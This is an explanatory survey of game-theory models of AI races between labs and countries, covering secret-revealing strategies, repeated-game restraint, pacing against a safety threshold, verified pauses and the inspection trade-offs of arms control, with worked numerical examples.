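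The group combined repeated games with Harsanyi's new theory of incomplete information. In the simplest version, one of several games is selected at random, and the players then play it repeatedly. Only one player knows which game it is, but both see every move, so the informed player gives the secret away by acting on it. Gilpin and Sandholm, in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe this as a choice between exploiting information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

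### Revealing part of a secret

Aumann and Maschler showed that the best course can be to reveal a secret in part. With a story added to the numbers, one of their examples goes as follows. A country has a secret advantage in either hacking or drones, and its rival considers the two equally likely. In each round the country uses one of them. The rival guards against hacking, guards against drones or counter-attacks. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains the other loses. The country's payoffs are:

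| Secret strength | Country uses | Rival guards against hacking | Rival guards against drones | Rival counter-attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Hacking | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Hacking | Drones | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Drones | Hacking | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Drones | Drones | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If the country always uses its real strength, the rival soon recognises that strength and guards against it, and the country gets 0 in every later round. If the country hides its strength completely by ignoring it when choosing what to use, the rival counter-attacks. The country's choice then matches its strength half the time, and its average payoff is again 0.

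The country can do better with a lottery. If its strength is hacking, it uses hacking in every round with probability 3/4, and otherwise uses drones in every round. If its strength is drones, it swaps these probabilities. Once the rival sees the country use hacking, it applies Bayes' rule and raises its probability that hacking is the country's strength from 1/2 to 3/4. If it sees drones, it lowers that probability to 1/4.

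Suppose the rival has seen hacking. If it guards against hacking, it loses 4 whenever the country is actually strong in drones, which is a quarter of the time, so it loses 1 on average. If it guards against drones, it loses 3 on average. If it counter-attacks, it loses 2 three-quarters of the time and gains 2 the rest of the time, so it again loses 1 on average. The same calculation applies in reverse if the rival has seen drones. The lottery therefore guarantees the country an average of 1 per round, compared with 0 under full secrecy or full openness.

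The country has to randomise because any fixed rule reveals either the whole secret or none of it to the rival. Randomising leaves the rival with enough doubt that every defence requires a sacrifice, while the country still uses its real strength most of the time.

Aumann and Maschler's general result gives the value of a secret for any starting belief. Let *p* be the rival's initial probability that the strength is hacking, and let *u*(*p*) be what the country can guarantee per round if it ignores its secret. In the long run, the most the country can guarantee per round is Cav *u*(*p*), where Cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is never below *u*. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. The graph of Cav *u* looks like a string stretched tightly over the peaks of *u*.

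| Rival's belief that the strength is hacking | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*: secret ignored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cav *u*: best long-run guarantee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Sorin's account of the proof has two main parts. The first, a "splitting lemma", shows that the informed player can use a lottery to produce any set of new beliefs that average out to the original one. In the example, 1/4 and 3/4 are equally likely and average 1/2. The second part shows that the uninformed player can prevent anything better. Each time the informed player gains extra by using the secret, the rival's belief must move, and its total movement is limited. Over *n* rounds, the extra gain per round is therefore at most a constant divided by the square root of *n*.

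Countries have less reason to hide their strengths in a short contest. If the example lasts one round, the country should use its real strength, which gives it an average of 2 whatever the rival does. A government that expects AI to settle its rivalry soon might likewise reveal abilities it would have hidden in a longer contest.

The research also covered cases closer to an AI race. If the rival cannot see moves directly, using a secret may not reveal it. A lab might benefit from a better training method for years if outsiders could see its products but not how it made them. Aumann and Maschler proved that a similar formula still holds, with *u* based on all strategies that reveal nothing, including those that use the secret. If both sides have secrets, the infinitely repeated game may have no single value, because what one side can guarantee itself may be less than what the other can hold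 it to.

The theorem applies only to zero-sum games. Rivals in an AI race can both lose from a disaster, so the theorem better fits narrower contests within the race, such as a cyberattack in which the attacker hides the target. In a separate chapter on non-zero-sum games, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found cases in which cooperation would be better for both sides but cannot occur in equilibrium, because of missing information, mistrust and the possibility of cheating.

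They also described the jointly controlled lottery, which lets two sides that distrust each other make a random choice together. Suppose an inspector and a country each write down a number from 1 to 5 without seeing the other's, and the inspector visits if the total is a multiple of 5. If either side gives each number an equal chance, the chance of a visit is exactly 20 per cent, whatever the other side does. This lottery could serve as von Stengel's roulette wheel, although the treaty would still have to make the inspector carry out the visit.

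### Whether governments randomise

Few published models of AI races seem to depend on mixed strategies. Ding's model of safety warnings does, because the rival accelerates after some warnings and not others. Rather than randomising, each lab gives a warning if its own reporting burden, which outsiders cannot see, is low enough, as in Harsanyi's argument. The inspection and concealment results come from older research on arms control and apply to AI mostly by analogy.

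Governments can easily randomise routine decisions, such as which data centre to inspect on a given day. It is harder to imagine a president deciding at random whether to start a secret AGI project. Purification is a more plausible reading, in which the president has definite reasons and the probability describes what a rival can work out about them. That reading makes the model harder to test. Inspectors can compare a predicted cheating rate of 2 per cent with the results of hundreds of visits, but a one-off decision gives almost no evidence of whether its probability was 2 or 20 per cent.

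A player's private reasons for acting can replace a real lottery only while they stay private. If an inspector visits whenever it has money to spare, anyone who has seen its budget can predict the visits. If it instead decides by a random draw that morning, a spy cannot learn the decision the night before.

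## Models of repeated play: when the threat of racing sustains restraint

The inspection games took the penalty for cheating as given. But no court can fine the United States or China for breaking an AI agreement, and two companies with an informal understanding can't sue each other over it. If rivals deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other's racing by racing in return, and the fear of that may keep both restrained.

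### A prisoner's dilemma with a future

Suppose two labs choose every quarter whether to race. A lab gets 5 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. In a single quarter this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race. If the contest has no fixed end, each lab can instead follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which it holds back until the other lab races and then races forever.

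Let δ be the discount factor. A lab that always holds back gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A lab that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Restraint is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that restraint is worth 5 and cheating 5.67 when δ is 0.4, while restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5 when δ is 0.6. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race forever.

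Milder punishments require more patience. Under tit-for-tat, a lab copies its rival's previous move, so it punishes one round of racing with only one round of its own. A rival can exploit this by racing every other round. At a discount factor of 0.6, alternating earns the rival 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady restraint. Tit-for-tat deters this strategy only when the discount factor is at least two-thirds.

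One weakness of grim trigger is that after a violation, both labs would rather return to restraint and get 3 each per round than race forever and get 1 each. A lab that expects to negotiate such a return has little reason to fear the punishment. One solution is a punishment that the victim doesn't want to cancel. The cheater holds back for one round while the victim races, which gives the victim 5 and the cheater 0, and then both hold back again. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is then worth 29.3, less than the 30 from steady restraint. The cheater accepts its punishment because refusing would only postpone it. This arrangement also needs a discount factor of at least two-thirds.

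Restraint is only one of many outcomes that repetition makes possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Here a lab can always secure 1 by racing. The labs could therefore get 3 each by both holding back, but one lab could also race alone half the time while both hold back the rest of the time, which gives it an average of 4 and its rival 1.5. They could even take turns racing alone, which requires a discount factor of only 0.25. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the labs are. The theorem can't be used to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

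### When cheating stays hidden

The example so far assumes that a lab notices a violation at once and responds in the next round. Suppose instead that cheating stays hidden for three rounds. The cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. Compared with restraint, it gains 2 per round before discovery and loses 2 per round afterwards. The threat deters cheating only if the rounds after discovery carry at least half of the total weight, which means δ³ ≥ 1/2, or a discount factor of at least 0.79.

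| Rounds before the rival responds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discount factor needed** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) includes the two-round case, as a "delayed" grim trigger that reacts to what happened two rounds earlier. The table also gives the longest response lag at which the threat still deters a lab with a given discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the threat deters a lab if its rival responds within six quarters, but not if the rival takes seven.

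If news of a violation arrives after an unpredictable delay, one lab may learn of it before the other lab knows that it has. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) describes a solution by Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, in which players respond only once the longest possible delay has passed. Everyone then acts on the same information, but how patient the players have to be depends on the longest delay rather than the average.

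### False alarms and forgiveness

Monitoring is also imperfect. A burst of chip purchases might be for a secret training run or a new cloud service. If one false alarm sets off a permanent race, restraint will eventually collapse even if nobody has cheated.

Suppose the labs share a monitoring system that raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the rounds in which both hold back. After an alarm, both race for a fixed number of rounds and then start again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

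| Chance of an alarm when a lab cheats | Shortest punishment that deters | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 rounds | 2.84 |
| 40% | 5 rounds | 2.69 |
| 20% | None | 1 |

(The averages give later rounds less weight, using the discount factor.) Racing forever after an alarm would lower the average to 2.38 in the first two rows, so forgiveness is valuable. But punishments must be longer when detection is worse. Once the chance of detection falls below about 21 per cent, even the threat of permanent racing doesn't deter cheating. At that level, a lab that cheats for a round usually goes undetected, and it has less to lose if it is caught, because a false alarm would eventually have ended restraint anyway.

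Tit-for-tat works especially badly when there are errors. If one lab wrongly believes that the other has raced, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and this continues until another error happens to end it. Each lab can stop the cycle by ignoring some apparent violations. If errors are rare and the discount factor is 0.9, a lab can ignore about a quarter of violations without making it worthwhile for the other to cheat. One error then leads to three acts of retaliation on average.

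The labs could also wait for more evidence before retaliating. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who cooperate until a statistical test gives them enough reason to suspect a violation. The paper compares this with anti-doping rules, under which officials track an athlete's blood values over time and impose a ban only when the whole record looks implausible. The model suits a promise to randomise because players see each other's actions but not the odds behind them. For instance, an inspector who keeps a promise to visit with a 20 per cent chance each quarter will make no visits in 41 per cent of years, so a single year without visits is only weak evidence of a broken promise.

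Capitaine and colleagues offer two tests. The first checks the record continuously and limits the chance of ever punishing an honest player, but it works only against cheats who keep to the same odds throughout. The second checks the record in separate batches and deters every pattern of cheating, but it does not limit the total risk of a false punishment over an endless game.

Either way, collecting evidence takes time. In the 40 per cent row of the table, if the labs punished after every alarm, the chance of a false punishment in ten rounds would be 40 per cent. If they instead reviewed ten rounds at a time and punished only after three or more alarms, that chance would fall to about 1 per cent, and they would catch 83 per cent of labs that cheated in all ten rounds. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a lab that can cheat for ten rounds before anyone responds will do so.

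### A last round or a decisive winner

In the last round, neither lab can threaten to race later, so both race. If they know in advance which round is the last, nothing they do in the round before it can affect what follows, so they race in that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the start.

*Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) notes that folk theorems for games with a fixed end need extra conditions. Having several equilibria in the one-round game helps, because the players can then reward good behaviour in the last round. Take the earlier game of chicken, in which a lab gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 1 for giving way and 0 if both race. If the labs play it twice, they can agree to hold back in the first round and toss a coin to decide who races in the second, when each will get 2.5 on average.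 A lab that races in the first round gains 1 but must give way in the second, where it loses 1.5 on average. Restraint therefore holds in the first round if the discount factor is at least two-thirds. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the players cannot reward restraint in this way.

Nobody knows when someone will win the AI race. If labs have a discount factor of 0.95 and expect the contest to end with probability *p* in each round, their effective discount factor is 0.95(1 − *p*). If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the threat of racing can still sustain restraint as long as *p* is below about 16 per cent. But if the labs expect that from some date onwards the end will be so close that only racing makes sense, that date acts as the last round, and restraint can unravel backwards from it.

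Cheating may also end the game sooner. Suppose that a lab racing alone for one round has a chance *w* of winning outright, and that a winner gets 5 in every later round with no fear of punishment. A cheater that fails to win gets 1 per round from then on. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is worth 14 + 36*w* and restraint 30, so cheating is the better choice once *w* exceeds 44 per cent. If victory is worth 20 per round instead of 5, the threshold falls to 9 per cent. Patell and Guest's power shift problem, in which AI makes breaking a promise more rewarding and punishment less likely, has the same effect.

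### A race against a moving safety threshold

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma every round starts afresh, whereas a lab that races to develop AI for a quarter keeps the progress it has made. The danger also depends on how advanced the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh include both features in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026. That month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

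Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A speed of 1 is racing and 0 is a pause, which a firm can end at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. A pause doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

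Before any disaster, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂),

where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two capabilities. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, so only the shared risk gives a firm any reason to slow down. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

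Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. The pacing profile has different instructions for different positions:

- **Level with each other.** The firms race until they reach the safety threshold and then advance at its speed, *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above it, they race.
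- **One firm ahead.** The follower races until it draws level. The leader picks the best moment to stop and let the follower catch up, or keeps racing if no such moment is worth the loss.

These instructions depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, so neither firm needs to remember past offences. If one firm pulls ahead, its rival chases it. If the leader then pauses to let the rival catch up, it accepts much the same penalty as the cheater that sat out a round earlier.

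### Two cutoffs

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the model with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. In their example, the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance above the threshold. They summarise it by an effective hazard of 0.9, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

If two level firms at the threshold both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) = 0.5 without risk, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times current profit. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β = 1, but with a hazard of 0.9, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times current profit. Both firms therefore prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

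Two cutoffs determine which profiles are equilibria. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example, and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which is 1.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the amount by which both firms' profits grow faster when both race than when both pace. If the hazard is below this cutoff, a firm does better by racing from the threshold whatever its rival does, so an agreement to pace cannot last.

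The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race anyway. If the firm slows down, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α and its rival doesn't slow down in return. This is a bigger loss, so a higher hazard is needed to justify it. The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)β apart, a distance that depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. If rival progress did no harm, the cutoffs would coincide, and there would be no range in which two firms could race although both preferred to pace.

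The example falls into that range. Suppose firm 1 is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. It considers slowing to the threshold's speed until its rival draws level, which takes 0.2 time units. The result depends on what happens next:

| Firm 1's choice | Value per unit of its current profit |
|---|---|
| Race at once | 0.3448 |
| Slow down, after which both firms race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down, after which both firms pace | 0.370 |

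Fudenberg and Koh give the first two figures, and the third follows from their formulas. If firm 1 slows alone, it gains a short period of safety but gives up its lead. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to keep the firm racing. If it expected its rival to pace afterwards, slowing down would be clearly better. In this range, a public commitment by both firms could matter even if nobody enforced it, because each would want to keep it as long as it expected the other to. Below the lower cutoff, an unenforced commitment would have no effect.

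Grim trigger, the threat to race forever after any departure from pacing, leads to the same lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing at every point along the way, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Above that cutoff, a firm would rather slow down than carry out the threat, but pacing can then survive without the threat.

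A moderate danger can therefore be worse than a large one. In the example, the firms race when the constant hazard is 0.4, and a disaster eventually becomes certain, whereas at 1.2 they can pace along the threshold and never face any risk.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms that pace then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. If *g* falls to 0.05, the lower cutoff rises to 0.95 and firms can no longer sustain pacing. Patience favours pacing too when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers later in a race.

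Restraint is much easier to keep than to restore. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and two level firms are already above the threshold. The formulas imply that they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 time units. If it would take longer, the lost growth and the risk during the wait outweigh the benefit of pausing, so the firms race forever, although they would have paced forever if they had started at the threshold.

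If the discount rate and a constant hazard add up to less than α, two firms can both earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Taking turns exposes them to disaster, so it helps their profits more than it helps anyone else. This does not arise in the example, where the discount rate alone is higher than α.

The model relies on firms being able to resume development after a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, stopping is irreversible, so players cannot threaten to start again.

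### Models that stay inside the company

Firms in the basic model see each other's progress as it happens, but real companies develop AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. For *L* units of time its rival sees nothing and continues to pace. By the time the first of the faster models appears, the cheater has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but cannot close the gap because both are now at full speed. The cheater keeps its lead until a disaster happens, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma its advantage ends when punishment begins.

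The effect of a lag in observing a rival depends on the same two cutoffs. Below the lower one, pacing is impossible with any lag. Above the upper one, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never responded. Between them, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, provided the hazard itself always stays below the upper cutoff. Racing is an equilibrium at any positive lag.

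Fudenberg and Koh don't give a numerical example of the maximum lag, but their formula produces one. With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, secret racing is worth

1/2.4 − e^(−2.4*L*) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9).

The figure 2.4 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the firm's own growth, plus 0.5 for the harm from a pacing rival, plus the hazard of 0.9. A racing rival does twice as much harm, so the total rises to 2.9. Secret racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and 0.417 if it never notices. Its value equals that of pacing, 0.4, when the rival takes about 0.61 time units to notice (our calculation). By then the cheater has a lead of about 0.3, which makes its profits 36 per cent higher than if the two firms were level.

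The maximum lag is very sensitive to the hazard:

| Constant hazard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest lag at which pacing survives** | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.87 | Any |

These units have no fixed length in months or years. If firms discount profits at 30 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit makes each unit ten years long, and 0.61 units is about six years. On that scale, however, the profits of two racing firms would grow by only about 10 per cent a year, which is very slow for leading AI companies. The example shows how a lag weakens restraint, but it cannot be used to estimate how long a lag real companies could tolerate.

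The gap between internal and public models may be growing. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to her sources, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That might protect the public from misuse, but rivals could no longer learn from releases how far a company has got.

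Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a model is harmless until deployment fits this situation poorly. Mills links unreleased models to some of the industry's most serious safety incidents and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Secret racing is less tempting than the formula implies if hidden models are dangerous from the start, because the firm runs the risk before it earns anything. But it is more tempting if hidden models help develop their successors, because a secret lead can then grow faster than the theoretical model's speed limit allows.

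A firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, because its rival then has less reason to fear a secret race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could provide the evidence, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such organisation's access to the most capable internal models at four companies. The lag would shrink only if the evaluators' findings reached the rival as well as the company they examined.

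The advice to reveal progress differs from what some one-shot models suggest, where learning that a rival is close makes both sides cut corners. Here, firms that know they are level can deter each other from speeding up, because each can respond as soon as the other does.

### Unequal firms, safety research and disputed risks

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same α, β and top speed, but one may start ahead, and a large lead can prevent pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that a leader at the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is below about 0.29. At that lead, its profits are about 2.4 times the follower's. A leader further ahead races because letting the follower catch up would take too long.

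Stafford and Trager (2022) model unequal rivals. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader has a reason to keep sharing because the laggard can resume racing if the sharing stops. A promise of money might not be credible, because the leader could stop paying later. When being ahead is very valuable, rivals in this model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This result is less encouraging for close rivals than Fudenberg and Koh's result for level firms.

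Restraint would be harder to monitor with more than two labs. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged each of five labs in 5 per cent of rounds, and the errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them in 23 per cent of rounds. The labs would have to decide whether all of them should race whenever one seemed to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's results do not cover this case.

These models also assume that firms cannot do more safety research and that slowing down does not affect the speed of safety progress. If safety research needs frontier models to study, as some supporters of racing argue, restraint slows the progress that the firms are waiting for. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is better than racing only if safety advances at a speed of at least 0.1 while the firms hold back. That is a fifth of the assumed speed, so pacing is still better after a fairly large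 slowdown in safety progress, but not if progress stops completely.

Finally, the model assumes that both firms know how dangerous it is to exceed the threshold and agree on where it lies. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm values racing at 1/(3 − 1 + 0.4) = 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races even if it is certain its rival would pace. No punishment by the first firm can change this, because the worst it can do is race too, and the second firm's estimate of 0.417 already allows for that.

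## A model of a verified pause between two countries

The threat to race if the other side commits a violation works only if there is still time to respond, and that time can shrink even while both sides comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how fast it shrinks, using a model of two countries that voluntarily pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Gan presents the result as a test for proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

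### How long a paused leader stays ahead

One country leads and the other follows. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader has developed. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share *f* of the capability gap *G*, so the follower's total speed is *a* + *fG*. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

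*T* = ln(1 + *fG*/*a*)/*f* months.

Suppose diffusion closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. If the leader stops, the follower needs ln(4.9)/0.133, or about 12 months, to catch up. It would need only six months if it kept its current speed, but diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower relies increasingly on its own slower research.

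This formula holds research speed constant. In Gan's full model, research speeds up, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated that share from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, and nobody has measured it.

A leader could use those 12 months to pause alone and do safety research. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent, if both countries race, to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length is only slightly safer, at 27 per cent, but it can last longer without the follower overtaking. The risk falls to 7 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as one country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country then has to go through the same dangerous stages, a 24-month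 pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

### The agreement game

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan uses these payoffs for each country, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Each country values survival at 1 and control over AI at a further 4. The two expect to share control equally unless one breaks out, so avoiding catastrophe is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to each. If both pause, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and pausing reduces each country's payoff by 0.2, so each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the risk is 40 per cent and development reduces each country's payoff by 0.8, so each gets 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

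The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring up front and then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. While one country is cheating, monitoring produces an average of *m* findings per month. A finding is useful to the other country only within a response window of *w* months, so that country catches the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). If it does, it restarts development and both race.

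As in the inspection game, deterrence does not require certain detection. With about a 32 per cent chance of being caught, a country that cheats expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than it gets by complying. A chance this high requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032, or about one finding every 31 months.

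Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price of 27 per unit of *m*, it will buy at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In the example, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when this condition holds.

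The punishment for cheating is a return to racing, as in a trigger strategy. It is credible because the victim's payoff is 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting. But with just enough monitoring to deter a rational government, one that cheats anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for at the start of the pause.

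### Why the time to respond shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and so closes that gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Months the follower needs to catch up** | 12 | 10.25 | 8.61 | 7.10 | 5.74 |
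| **Findings per month needed to deter it** | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.067 |
| **Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring** | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, so a fixed standard for inspectors also stops working.

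Gan then changes the inputs one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

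Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan cuts the assumed 10 per cent risk by 32 per cent, based on a simulation, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

In Gan's example of a 36-month pause with half-price monitoring, the game stops applying after month 31.8, but cooperation does not fail then. The pause would end before a country that cheated after that date could catch up.

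Time is shortest when the two countries are close rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and monitoring at the original price cannot deter it. If monitoring were half the price, the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

### Assumed inputs

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took other inputs from a scenario. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, but it depends on a country that cheats being able to use the new computing power.

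Gan also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause loses its strategic position. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research is slow. The example therefore fits a world where a country can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

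The leader might cheat too, and Gan assumes the follower would then have a fixed 12 months to respond. If this window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation in the model ends at month 12.4.

The payoffs are based on a lower risk than the simulation uses. With the simulation's 80 per cent risk from racing, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research makes the threat to restart credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. But if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost at once. Greater danger made restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but here it can also make the leader unwilling to restart the race, which removes the threat that deters cheating.

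### When inspection helps an enemy

Gan measures the cost of monitoring in resources and leaves out what inspections might reveal to an enemy. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the inspectors' budget as negligible compared with the cost of weapons or war. They argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance also exposes a state to attack.

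In this model, one state can arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state can offer concessions, attack or arm in response. A deal needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 per period, has a 30 per cent chance of success and is worth 50 if it succeeds. Ignoring discounting, cheating for one period brings an average gain of 14. If the state would lose benefits worth 20 when its cheating was discovered, the chance of discovery must be at least 70 per cent to deter it. The other side always learns of a successful programme, so inspectors must catch about 57 per cent of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If inspections that thorough would also show the other side how to win a war, the two states cannot make a deal.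 Without that danger they could always make one, because the inspected state could allow more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm, as in Gan's model.

Their clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

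Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies. Verifying limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower access. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned without learning the design of permitted missiles.

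Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

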